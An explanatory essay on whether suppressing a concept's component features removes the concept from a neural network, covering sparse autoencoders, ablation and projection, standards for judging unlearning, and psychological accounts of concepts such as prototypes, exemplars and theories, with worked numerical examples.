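# Does suppressing a concept's component features remove the concept from a model?

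## What does it mean to suppress a feature or remove a concept?

Concept erasure is the attempt to make a chosen concept unavailable to a trained neural network. A concept, such as "bird", is whatever a person or model uses to treat different things as members of one kind and to draw inferences about them. Its component features are the properties that help make it up or signal it. For "bird", these include having feathers, laying eggs and usually flying. Researchers can now find places inside a network that respond to such properties and switch them off. Psychologists' accounts of concepts differ on whether a model that has lost "has feathers", "lays eggs" and "flies" has also lost "bird".

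People want to remove concepts from models for several unrelated reasons. Networks memorise personal data from the web, and European privacy law gives people a right to have theirs erased. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, recount that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, that a court later overturned the decision, and that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyrighted content. Developers also want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible, before they release a model. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from a network's internal states, gives two other reasons. One is fairness, which requires that a classifier not be able to use gender or race. The other is to learn what a model relied on by removing a concept and seeing what stops working.

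### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. Training sets the weights, and after that only the lists change with the input. An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) or one image patch. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this stream as a shared communication channel in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. What an early layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

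Looking for "has feathers" in a single neuron, which is one number in the network's activations, mostly fails because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of thing, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains. Researchers therefore look for directions in the activations. A model feature is a direction that responds to a recognisable property and has a strength on each input. If an activation had only two numbers, a direction would be an arrow on a sheet of paper. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the geometry is the same. Barez and colleagues also require that turning a feature up or down changes the model's behaviour towards the concept. They treat the idea that concepts are straight directions as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

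There are two ways to find such directions. One is to start from a concept, collect inputs with and without it, and train a probe, a small classifier that reads the concept from the activations. The probe's own weights then supply a direction. The other is to split activations into parts with no concept in mind and work out afterwards what each part responds to. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few learned directions from a large dictionary:

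h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, each a is its strength on this input, and b is a constant offset. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the strengths as a = σ(W·h + c), where W and c are learned and σ turns negative or weak values into zero. The second half, the decoder, adds the directions up. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard training method, which minimises the squared distance between h and its reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. Because of this penalty, only a handful of directions are active on any one token, though the dictionary may hold many thousands.

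The equation uses ≈ because the reconstruction always misses part of the activation, and editing the feature strengths cannot change that part. Researchers also disagree about how well SAE directions match the properties people would name.

### Five ways to interfere with a feature

Take a made-up activation of three numbers, for the word "goose" in a story about a farm, and suppose that three features are active on it:

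- feathers, with direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 4
- flight, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 5
- farmyard, with direction (0, 0, 1) and strength 2

The sum is (4, 0, 0) + (3, 4, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (7, 4, 2). The feather and flight directions overlap. Some directions must overlap if a network has more features than its activations have numbers.

Ablation removes a feature's contribution. In zero ablation, the researcher sets the feather strength to 0, which leaves (3, 4, 2). The first number is still 3 because flight also contributes to it, so a later layer that uses the first number to detect feathers still gets a fair amount of signal.

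Mean ablation sets the feature to its average strength over a large sample of inputs instead of to zero. If that average is 0.5, the result is (3.5, 4, 2). Researchers use it because zero may be an abnormal value for some parts of a network, and that alone could disrupt later layers. SAE features are zero most of the time, so the choice usually makes little difference for them. It matters more when researchers ablate a whole layer's output.

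Negative clamping, used by Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, goes further than zero ablation. It sets a feature to a fixed negative strength whenever the feature is active and leaves it alone otherwise. A clamp of −6 on feathers gives (−3, 4, 2). A sentence about gravel has a feather strength of 0, not −6, so the clamped activation may be unlike any that occurs in normal use. If clamping destroys some ability and zero ablation does not, the negative strength is a likely reason, and in that case the result is poor evidence about what happens when a concept only loses a property.

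Projecting out a direction w subtracts everything that lies along it, whichever feature put it there:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

For the feather direction, h·w is 7, and projection gives (0, 4, 2), which leaves nothing along that direction. Projection is more thorough than zero ablation here, but less selective. The reading along the flight direction falls from 7.4 to 5.0 under zero ablation and to 3.2 under projection.

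All four methods act on activations, so they work only while the model runs with the extra code attached. Removing the code restores the original model. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that their own method leaves the knowledge in the weights.

An edit to the weights is saved in the model file, so every copy of the edited model has it. Suppose the feather signal came from one neuron with output weights (2, 0, 1), which fired at strength 2 and so added (4, 0, 2) to the total. Changing those weights to (0, 0, 1) makes the neuron add (0, 0, 2), and the activation becomes (3, 4, 2), the same as under zero ablation. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this. It uses an SAE to split neurons' output weights into features, sets the target concept's features to negative values (a clamp rather than an ablation),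 then rebuilds the weights and puts them back. Each rebuilding adds a small error, so the method edits only neurons in which the target features are strong. Ashuach and colleagues instead retrain the model lightly, so that the chosen features stay weak on texts about the unwanted subject while activations on harmless texts stay close to the original. A company that serves a model through its own interface can keep a run-time edit in place, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave that edit out.

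### Five standards of removal

In the neighbouring field of machine unlearning, a method changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. On the classical definition, the edited model must be statistically indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without that material. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that meet this definition. The test is sensible for requests to delete particular records but works less well for concepts. A model probably learns "bird" from a great many documents, each contributing a little, and a model retrained without some of them could still form the concept from the rest. Yoon and colleagues themselves point out that "forget Stephen King" could refer to his biography, his books, quotations from them or discussion of adaptations.

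For concepts, then, it is more useful to ask what exactly has gone. Five standards, each usually harder to meet than the one before, separate the possibilities:

1. The output standard: the concept is absent from what the model produces.
2. The probe standard: no probe can read the concept from the activations.
3. The use standard: nothing downstream in the model uses the concept.
4. The recovery standard: the concept does not return after restoration or brief retraining.
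5. The context standard: the model cannot work the concept out again from context.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) divides the scale differently, into three levels (suppressed behaviour, weakened internal representations and true forgetting). It relates them to what an attacker can do, from sending ordinary prompts to holding the weights. Setting every weight to zero would meet all five standards, because none of them covers damage to the rest of the model. Xu and colleagues assess that damage separately, as specificity and utility.

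The output standard is the easiest to test, and a model can meet it without having lost anything. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes methods that aim only to meet this standard, by changing the prompt, the activations or the final scores from which the model picks its next word. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question about birds passes. Yoon and colleagues observe that a model that refuses every question about the material can score better on common measures of forgetting than one that never saw it, because the model that never saw it still makes some partly correct guesses. For a children's chatbot that should not discuss guns, refusing to answer may be enough. But the middle layers may still represent guns as clearly as before, with only the last step blocked, in which case a probe will detect the concept there.

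*LEACE* gives an exact definition of the probe standard. Activations guard a concept against a family of classifiers if no classifier in the family can use them to predict the concept better than a constant guess. For example, if 60 of 100 inputs are about birds, the best constant guess is a 60% chance of "bird" for every input, and no probe in the family can do better if the activations guard the concept. This guarantee applies only to that family, so a more complex probe might still predict the concept when no linear probe can.

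This is also why a model may still use a concept that no probe can read. According to *LEACE*, the failure of probes to read a concept shows that the model cannot use it only if the probes are expressive enough relative to the model. The remaining layers of a network are a large nonlinear function, and they may extract what a simple probe cannot. They may also pick up the concept from other words in the sentence, which a probe at one position cannot access. Conversely, as Barez and colleagues stress, a probe can read information that no later computation uses, so a model might meet the use standard and fail the probe standard. The list therefore orders the standards only roughly by difficulty, and meeting a harder one does not guarantee meeting an easier one.

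Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, researchers project out the direction a probe has found and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. A substantial change suggests that the model was using the information, provided the projection did not damage anything else. No change is much weaker evidence that the information was unused, because the model may have relied on a redundant copy elsewhere.

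The output, probe and use standards all concern what a model computes on the inputs tested, but the weights can hold more than those inputs reveal. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that linear probes may recover information from activations but are not powerful enough to detect what the weights contain. This limitation is the reason for the recovery standard, which distinguishes suppression from deletion. A suppressed concept no longer shows in the output, but its representation remains inside the model. Deletion removes the representation itself, so restoring or lightly retraining the model does not bring the concept back.

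Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, test for this in image classifiers by restoration. They pick out the SAE features specific to a class of images and move their strengths in the edited model back towards those in the original:

restored = edited + α (original − edited)

Setting α = 1 restores the original value, and a larger α exceeds it. If the edited model then recognises the class again, Jang and colleagues count the class as suppressed. But the test restores some of the missing signal, so success is more direct evidence that the later layers still respond to those features than that the edited model had kept them.

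The relearning test trains the edited model briefly and measures how fast the concept returns. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) classes forgetting as reversible if this training brings performance on the removed material almost back to its starting level, and as irreversible if a significant gap remains. But any model can learn the material from being taught it, so the test has to distinguish recovery from new learning. Deeb and Roger do this by randomly splitting the removed facts into two sets that give no clues to each other, then retraining on one set and testing on the other. For example, one person's birthday can't be inferred from other people's, so if birthdays left out of the retraining come back, the weights still contained them. Their formal ideal is that the edited weights carry zero information about the answer, meaning that the weights would not differ in any predictable way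 if the true answer had been different. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares the edited model with one retrained without the material, which should not recover it from the same further training.

Even complete deletion does not guarantee that a model meets the context standard. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that builds concepts out of simpler ones. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail; a tiger is a big, striped cat; a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If "tiger" is perfectly deleted, "big" and "striped" have to stay because "zebra" is also built from them, so a user can enable the model to reason about tigers again by describing a big, striped cat in the prompt. A better deletion method would not prevent this, because the same description would work on a model that had never learned about tigers. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) describes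 a related route, in which a model reaches a removed fact through a different chain of reasoning.

This is arguably ordinary learning from a description rather than a failure of removal. Whether it matters depends on why someone wanted the concept removed. Shumailov and colleagues limit their argument to forbidden capabilities, such as weapons development, and exclude privacy requests. A model discloses nothing new when it repeats a private address that the user typed into the prompt, but a weapon recipe that it can work out from permitted chemistry is as dangerous as one it remembers.

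## What are concepts made of, according to psychology?

In Shumailov and colleagues' example, a user restores the deleted concept "tiger" by describing a big, striped cat. This works because a few words pick out tigers well enough. For most of the history of philosophy, people expected every concept to have an exact description. On this definitional, or classical, view, a concept is a list of conditions that are each necessary for membership and jointly sufficient for it. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999), a survey of the field, uses the stock example "bachelor", which would consist of "is not married", "is male" and "is an adult". Something is a bachelor if and only if it meets all three conditions.

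The view is appealing because it would explain learning, classification and reference with one structure. People would learn a concept by putting its conditions together, classify things by checking the conditions, and refer to whatever meets them. Some concepts do work like this. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, recalls a judge's instructions to a London jury on receiving stolen goods: the accused must have had the property, somebody must already have stolen it, and the accused must have known it was stolen.

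Few definitions have survived outside law, mathematics and parts of science. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in 1953 that games have no feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. Chess has a winner, for example, but a child's game of throwing a ball against a wall doesn't. People also don't classify things as if they were consulting a definition. In *Natural categories* (1978), Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg gave 30 students 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" and asked them on two occasions whether the first item belonged to the second category. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but they disagreed about items like bookends and often gave a different answer for these the second time.

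A defender of the view that concepts are definitions can reply that "furniture" has a precise meaning that each speaker has only partly learned. Hampton, in *Concepts as Prototypes*, accepts that this position is defensible but notes that, even if it is true, people could have something other than a definition in their heads. What is in their heads matters for removal, because an edit to a mind or a network changes what is inside it, not the official meaning of the word.

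### Prototypes

*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) tested Wittgenstein's remark experimentally. It used six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) with 20 items each, ranging from obvious members to doubtful ones, such as "chair" and "telephone" for furniture. Each of 400 students saw six items and had a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then scored each item by adding up the weights of its attributes. If 14 of the 20 vehicles have wheels, for example, "has wheels" adds 14 to a car's score and nothing to a sled's.

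These scores correlated closely with other people's ratings of how good an example of the category each item was, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Yet four categories had only one attribute that was true of all 20 items in the category, and two had none. Even a shared attribute could be useless as a definition, like "you eat it" for fruit. The most typical members did have a lot in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared 2. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel so sure a definition exists because, when they hear "vehicle", they think of typical ones like cars and buses.

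On the prototype account, then, a concept is a weighted summary of the properties its members tend to have. Hampton's version adds a threshold, so that something belongs to the category if its match with the summary is good enough:

score(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

x is a member if score(x) ≥ θ

Each f is 1 if x has the property and 0 if it does not, each w is the weight of that property, and θ is the threshold. Suppose that for "bird" the weights are 4 for feathers, 3 for flying, 2 for laying eggs and 1 for singing, with a threshold of 5. A robin scores 10, a penguin 6 and a bat 3. The penguin is only just above the threshold, which is why people call it an odd sort of bird. Anything that scores very close to 5 is a borderline case, and a little randomness in the weights would make people change their minds about it, as McCloskey and Glucksberg's students did about borderline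 items. Hampton mentions that the 1994 edition of the American psychiatric manual uses the same structure, allowing a diagnosis when a patient has had some number of symptoms from a longer list, with no single symptom required.

Graded typicality ratings alone can't show that a concept lacks a definition. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 a better odd number than 447, although everyone knows the definition of an odd number and knows that being odd does not come in degrees. The shortage of shared attributes in Rosch and Mervis's lists is stronger evidence that a concept lacks a definition. Rosch and Mervis presented family resemblance as a description of how categories are structured and made no claim about how the mind processes them. Rosch later doubted that people store prototypes at all.

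### Exemplars

In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that people remember individual cases rather than a summary that discards them. On this exemplar account, a concept is a set of remembered instances, and a new thing counts as a bird if it is more like remembered birds than like remembered non-birds.

To measure how alike two things are, Medin and Schaffer compare them property by property. A match counts as 1 and a mismatch as some number between 0 and 1, smaller for more noticeable differences. They then multiply:

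similarity(x, y) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

The probability that a person puts x in category A is its summed similarity to all the stored members of A, divided by its summed similarity to everything stored:

P(A | x) = Σ similarity(x, members of A) / Σ similarity(x, all stored cases)

Multiplying the values for each property, instead of adding them, allows one serious mismatch to outweigh any number of matches. A shop mannequin resembles a person in shape, size and clothes, and each of these matches would raise its score in a weighted sum. But its value for "alive" is near 0, which brings the whole product close to 0. A property can therefore be close to necessary even if the concept has no definition.

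The two rules gave opposite predictions in Medin and Schaffer's second experiment. Thirty-two people learned to sort nine cards, showing shapes that varied in colour, form, size and number, into categories A and B. With each property coded as 1 or 0, the A cards were 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and the B cards were 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. For every property, 1 is the more common value among the A cards, so the prototype of A is 1111, which nobody saw during training. Card 1110 differs from the prototype in one property, and card 1010 differs in that property and in form. Any weighted sum that gives form a positive weight therefore predicts that 1110 is easier to learn than 1010.

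But 1110 differs in one feature from two B cards and only one other A card, whereas 1010 differs in one feature from two A cards and no B cards. The table shows the multiplication rule's results when every mismatch counts as 0.2 (a value chosen here for illustration), alongside the mistakes people made.

| Card | Differences from prototype | Similarity to A cards | Similarity to B cards | Predicted "A" answers | Average errors in learning |
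|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 1 | 1.32 | 0.41 | 76% | 4.9 |
| 1010 | 2 | 1.42 | 0.13 | 92% | 3.3 |

People found the card further from the prototype easier, as the exemplar account predicts, but the result is not decisive. Only 19 of the 32 people completed a run through the cards without an error, and on a later test the difference between the two cards was too small to be reliable. Memorising nine cards in an afternoon may also have little in common with how people learn an everyday concept like "bird".

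Still, the exemplar account can explain evidence that seems to favour prototypes. In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to classify random dot patterns, each a distortion of one of a few originals. People who had never seen the originals classified them easily, as if they had worked out the average. Medin and Schaffer reply that the average is close to more of the remembered patterns than any other new pattern is, so people could also classify it easily by comparing it with those memories. They similarly explain why people forget the patterns they studied faster than they lose the ability to classify the average. As memories blur, mismatches matter less, and a studied pattern loses the advantage of exactly matching the memory of it.

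In 1986 Robert Nosofsky extended the model to properties that vary continuously, such as size. In its simplest form, similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

similarity(x, y) = exp(−c Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − yᵢ|)

Here aᵢ is the attention a person pays to property i, and c sets how quickly similarity fades. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so when every property takes only two values, this formula reduces to Medin and Schaffer's rule. Nosofsky and Johansen, in *Exemplar-based accounts of “multiple-system” phenomena in perceptual categorization*, argue that a single model of this kind can also reproduce results that others credited to rules or prototypes. Hampton nonetheless thinks there is good evidence that people form prototypes under some conditions. How people learn a concept may depend partly on the person, since in these experiments some look for a rule, others memorise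 the cases, and others learn nothing.

People can behave exactly as if they had stored a summary of a concept when they haven't. This matters for removal because a person who relies on exemplars has no entry for "birds have feathers" to delete, only memories of many birds with feathers.

### Theories

Both of these accounts depend on similarity, and similarity depends on which properties count. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made this point in 1985 in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence*. Plums and lawnmowers have endless properties in common: both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, both can fall, and neither can hear well. A zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse if stripes matter enough. Murphy and Medin thought that people's beliefs about how the world works determine which properties matter. Another of their examples is a party guest who jumps into a swimming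 pool fully dressed. Onlookers conclude that the guest is drunk because drunkenness explains the jump, though few people have "jumps into pools in clothes" on a mental list of the properties of drunks.

On the theory account, beliefs about causes and explanations hold a concept together, and its properties follow from them. A simple version has a hidden cause with observable effects. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example of flu, where people know that a virus and a runny nose go together and also that the virus produces the runny nose. If the effects are independent once the cause is known, the odds that the cause is present are

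odds(cause | f₁, …, fₙ) = odds(cause) × [P(f₁ | cause) / P(f₁ | no cause)] × … × [P(fₙ | cause) / P(fₙ | no cause)]

If one patient in ten at a clinic has flu, the starting odds of flu are 1 to 9. Fever occurs in 80% of patients with flu and 10% of the others, so a fever multiplies the odds by 8. A runny nose occurs in 90% of patients with flu and 30% of the others, so it multiplies the odds by 3. A patient with both symptoms has odds of 24 to 9, or a 73% chance of flu.

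Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted sum, so in ordinary cases judging by a hidden cause gives the same result as judging by a prototype. The two differ when someone knows how a property came about. If the patient has just been chopping onions, and onions make everyone's nose run, then the runny nose is no longer evidence of flu. Its factor drops from 3 to 1, and the chance of flu falls to 47%. A prototype with fixed weights would still count the runny nose as evidence of flu.

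In Frank Keil's studies of transformed animals, published in 1989, children heard about an animal that was born a skunk but came to look and behave like a cat, and they said it was still a skunk. In other versions, doctors changed one animal to look like another. Children of about five often judged the animal by its new appearance, while older children judged it by what it had been. All ages accepted that a coffee pot rebuilt as a bird feeder had become a bird feeder, so the older children were not just reluctant to change names. They seem to have believed that an animal has something inside that makes it what it is, whether or not they could say what.

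An experiment by Lance Rips the same year, which *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* takes as its starting point, separated classification from similarity more directly. People considered a round object halfway in size between a pizza and a quarter, the US coin. They rated it more similar to the quarter but classified it as a pizza, presumably because a mint makes every quarter the same size, whereas a cook can make a pizza of any size. However, comparing sizes alone would produce the same similarity ratings, since an object three inches across is two inches wider than every quarter and more than two inches narrower than nearly every pizza. When Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the study in 1994, people's classifications differed from their similarity ratings only if they had to explain their thinking aloud. Causal knowledge may therefore affect classification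 mainly when people stop to reason.

Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues measured how much a property's place in a causal chain affects category judgements. They told people about an invented animal that tends to eat fruit, which tends to give it sticky feet, which let it build nests in trees. People thought an animal with every property except eating fruit was a poorer member of the kind than one with every property except building nests. *Bridging the Gap between Similarity and Causality* (Bloch-Mullins, 2018) reports that Ahn's group found greater weight for properties earlier in the chain in classification, typicality ratings, free sorting and similarity judgements.

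The theory account is also incomplete, because its supporters rarely spell out what a person's theory of birds contains. Hampton thinks that once they do, the result looks much like a prototype with added information about how its properties depend on one another, such as that birds need their wings to fly. That fairly describes how the theory would be written down, but the prototype can't explain Keil's skunk without the added information.

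### Are features parts of a concept?

None of these experiments shows whether "has feathers" is literally part of the concept "bird". Laurence and Margolis distinguish two senses in which a concept can be structured. On the containment model, a concept has other concepts as parts, just as the phrase "dropped the accordion" contains "accordion", and nobody can think the whole without thinking the part. On the inferential model, a concept stands in a special relation to other concepts, usually a disposition to infer one from the other. For example, someone can think of red without thinking of colour, but is disposed to conclude that a red thing is coloured.

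The weights in the bird example fit either model. They might belong to the features that make up the concept "bird", or they might measure how readily a person moves between thinking of feathers and thinking of birds. The containment model suits definitions best. It suits prototypes less well, because people can think of penguins as birds without supposing that they fly.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher, went further and argued that almost every concept expressed by a single word has no parts. On this atomist view, "bird" is about birds because of a reliable connection between birds in the world and the thought "bird", whatever else the thinker believes about them. One of Fodor's reasons was that definitions had failed to explain concepts. Another was that people understand new combinations of concepts by understanding their parts, and prototypes don't combine in the right way. A goldfish is a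 typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, so nobody could build the prototype of "pet fish" just by combining the prototypes of "pet" and "fish".

If, as atomism holds, "bird" is not built out of simpler concepts, it is hard to see how anyone learns it. Fodor at one time accepted that most such concepts must be innate. Few people agreed, and philosophers have since described ways to acquire a new concept without assembling it from old ones. Atomism alone also doesn't account for the cases of penguins, bookends or transformed skunks. Laurence and Margolis therefore propose a compromise in which a concept is an atom linked to several kinds of structure. The atom refers and combines with other concepts, and people use the linked structures to classify things and draw inferences.

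These views differ on what a researcher could be removing, because component features may make up a concept or only signal it. If "bird" contains "has feathers", then removing "has feathers" takes away part of "bird" and leaves at best a damaged version of it. If the relation is inferential, the representation of feathers, the representation of birds, and the links between them can be removed separately. Someone could lose the idea of feathers altogether and keep "bird", with one fewer thing to infer from it and one fewer way to recognise it. On Fodor's view, "bird" is an atom that has related concepts but no component features, so the only way to delete the concept is to delete the atom itself.

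The answer may differ between concepts. "Bachelor" plausibly contains the feature "unmarried", since it is hard to say what would be left of the concept without it. Containment is much less plausible for "bird" and for most of the concepts that people want to remove from language models. Rating experiments are a poor way to settle the question because they measure only what people conclude. Patients who have lost knowledge of particular features through brain damage provide more direct evidence.

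### Three structures or one?

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers used to dispute whether concepts are prototypes, exemplars or theories, but have gradually come to agree that people use all three, even for the same subject. A birdwatcher might recognise a robin by its general look, identify an unusual duck by remembering one from last winter, and count a bald chick as a bird because its parents are birds. Researchers now disagree about what to call the concept.

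Edouard Machery argues in *Doing Without Concepts* (2009) that psychologists should stop using the term "concept". On his reading, they use it for the knowledge about a subject that people retrieve by default, in any context, when they classify or reason. He argues that at least three sorts of knowledge fit this description and that they have too little in common to form a scientific kind. Prototypes hold information about typical properties, exemplars about individuals, and theories about causes, and the mind processes each differently. He concludes that it is a mistake to ask what concepts in general are like, and that psychologists would do better to study the three separately.

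One reply denies that people retrieve the same knowledge by default every time. Someone planning to hunt birds and someone planning to keep one as a pet think of different facts about them. Machery thinks that only a fixed store of knowledge could explain why people classify so consistently, but a fact such as "dogs bark" could come to mind in nearly every context without belonging to a fixed store. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science replies differently. It reserves "concept" for the mental representation that refers to birds, and calls the varied information this representation gives access to "conceptions". On this view, which is close to Laurence and Margolis's atom with links, someone's conceptions of birds can change a great deal while the concept stays the same.

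Daniel Weiskopf, a pluralist, accepts much of Machery's evidence but keeps the word "concept". On his view, a prototype of birds, a set of remembered birds and a small theory of birds are three different kinds of concept, and a person may have all three. Pluralists must then explain how these concepts stay consistent with one another. When the birdwatcher learns that birds descend from dinosaurs, the fact applies to both the robin and the duck, so the three concepts must at least be connected. Pluralists can accept such connections, but the more there are, the less it matters whether we count three concepts or one.

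Hybrid views hold that each category has a single concept, with the prototype, the exemplars and the theory as its parts. This explains why what people learn through one part is available through the others. Machery objects that the parts of one concept should work together, whereas these can give opposite answers. For example, a whale resembles a fish but is a mammal according to biological theory. Defenders of hybrid views can reply that most adults classify whales without trouble because they let the theory overrule the resemblance. This is some evidence that the parts do work together, though a pluralist could say that three linked concepts work together in the same way.

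Bloch-Mullins rejects all of these positions because they assume that judging similarity and applying causal knowledge are separate activities. People need causal knowledge to select the properties relevant to similarity, as the plum and the lawnmower show, and Bloch-Mullins argues that accounts based on causal knowledge also depend on similarity. Bloch-Mullins instead proposes a single process that uses both throughout. The proposal is only a sketch, and Bloch-Mullins presents the experiments as illustrations of the problem rather than proof of the solution. If this proposal is right, though, removing a person's prototype of a bird would also change their theory of birds.

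## What should happen to a concept when some of its features are removed?

Each psychological account of concepts implies a prediction about what is left of "bird" once a person or a model loses "has feathers" and "flies". Psychologists built these accounts to explain how people classify ordinary, intact cases, so the predictions below are extrapolations, not reported findings. The predictions also depend on which of two operations "losing a feature" refers to.

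### Absent or ignored

The first operation marks the feature as absent, which is information about the animal, like seeing that a plucked robin has no feathers. The second leaves the feature out of the comparison, so it no longer matters whether the animal has feathers. This is like seeing a robin's outline at dusk, when it's too dark to tell whether it has any.

Under a definition, the two operations have opposite effects. Marking "unmarried" as absent in every case means that nobody meets all three conditions for "bachelor", so the concept applies to no one. Deleting "unmarried" from the list turns "unmarried man" into "man", and the concept applies to more people than before. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, gives the general rule. A concept's intent is the set of properties that defines it, its extent is the set of things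 it applies to, and when one shrinks the other grows:

c′ is more abstract than c ⇔ intent(c′) ⊂ intent(c) ⇔ extent(c) ⊂ extent(c′)

One operation produces a concept with no members and the other produces a different, usable concept, so neither leaves a weakened version of "bachelor".

In some other models, marking a feature as absent and skipping it have the same effect. Wood and Blair (2010), in *Informed inferences of unknown feature values in categorization*, point this out for a network that adds up weighted features, coded 1 for present and 0 for absent. Neither an absent feature nor a skipped one adds anything to the total. But this depends on the coding. Medin and Schaffer write additive models with +1 for a value that favours the category and −1 for a value that counts against it. With that coding, an absent feature lowers the total, while a skipped one leaves it unchanged.

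Zero ablation is closer to marking a feature as absent than to making the network ignore it. An SAE feature has a strength of zero on most inputs that lack the property, so setting a feathers feature to zero gives later layers roughly the signal they would get from an animal without feathers. Clamping the feature to a negative value goes further in the same direction. To make the network ignore feathers, a researcher would also have to change the later layers so that they respond the same way whether or not the feature is active.

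People who lack information about a feature often do neither of these things. Wood and Blair taught 75 students to identify four invented species of bird from written descriptions. In one version, a common species had a fin and a tail, and a rare species had a fin and spikes. The students then classified birds with both a tail and spikes. They chose the common species 60% of the time if the description included a fin, 57% if it said the fin was unknown, and 28% if it said there was no fin. When the fin was unknown, they apparently assumed it was there, since every bird with a tail or spikes had had one during training.

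In a second experiment, 60 other students saw the unknown case straight after training, when every bird they had seen had exactly two features. They chose the common species 38% of the time, close to the 32% for a bird with no fin. They seem to have concluded that a bird with a tail and spikes could not have a third feature. Wood and Blair also tried a model that fills in the feature's average value, much as mean ablation does. It predicted 45% in the first experiment and 50% in the second, which fitted neither result. If later layers of a network can also infer a missing property from the others, they may undo part of an ablation.

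### Prototypes lose their least typical members first

Suppose the prototype of "bird" weights feathers at 3, flying and having a beak at 2 each, and laying eggs, singing and building nests at 1 each, with a threshold of 5. An emperor penguin has feathers and a beak and lays eggs, but doesn't build a nest.

- Robin, intact: 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10
- Robin without feathers and flying: 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5
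- Penguin, intact: 3 + 2 + 1 = 6
- Penguin without feathers: 2 + 1 = 3

The robin loses half its score but still just counts as a bird, while the penguin drops out of the category after losing one property. Hampton treats an item's typicality as how far its score exceeds the threshold, which is also how much the score can fall before the item leaves the category. Removal should therefore affect penguins and ostriches well before robins, and a researcher who tests an edited model only on robins could conclude that the edit did nothing. The edited robin, at exactly 5, is a borderline case, so the first sign of damage to typical members may be inconsistent answers.

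Lowering the threshold would not repair the concept. A turtle also has a beak and lays eggs, so it scores 3, the same as a penguin without feathers. Any threshold low enough to include the penguin again would also include the turtle.

Ignoring the features causes a different error. Suppose the classifier skips feathers and flying and requires half of the remaining weight, which is 2.5 out of 5. The robin scores 5, and the penguin and the turtle score 3 each, so the classifier still recognises both birds but also labels the turtle a bird. An evaluation that checks only whether the model still recognises birds would miss this error.

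### Exemplars depend on where the edit happens

For the exemplar account, suppose that someone remembers five animals and codes each for feathers, flying, a beak and singing, in that order. The robin and the sparrow are 1111, the penguin is 1010, the bat is 0100 and the dog is 0000. Each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. A new robin matches two of the remembered birds exactly and differs from the penguin in two properties:

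similarity to birds = 1 + 1 + 0.2² = 2.04

similarity to non-birds = 0.2³ + 0.2⁴ = 0.0096

P(bird) = 2.04 / (2.04 + 0.0096) = 0.995

Marking feathers and beak as absent turns the new robin into 0101, while the memories stay as they were:

similarity to birds = 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2⁴ = 0.0816

similarity to non-birds = 0.2 + 0.2² = 0.24

P(bird) = 0.0816 / (0.0816 + 0.24) = 0.25

Leaving both properties out means comparing the animals only on flying and singing:

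similarity to birds = 1 + 1 + 0.2² = 2.04

similarity to non-birds = 0.2 + 0.2² = 0.24

P(bird) = 2.04 / (2.04 + 0.24) = 0.89

So the loss of the same two properties makes the robin look more like a bat in one case and leaves it fairly clearly a bird in the other. The same calculation for the other animals gives these probabilities of the answer "bird":

| New animal | Intact | Feathers and beak absent | Feathers and beak ignored |
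|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.995 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Penguin | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Bat | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Dog | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

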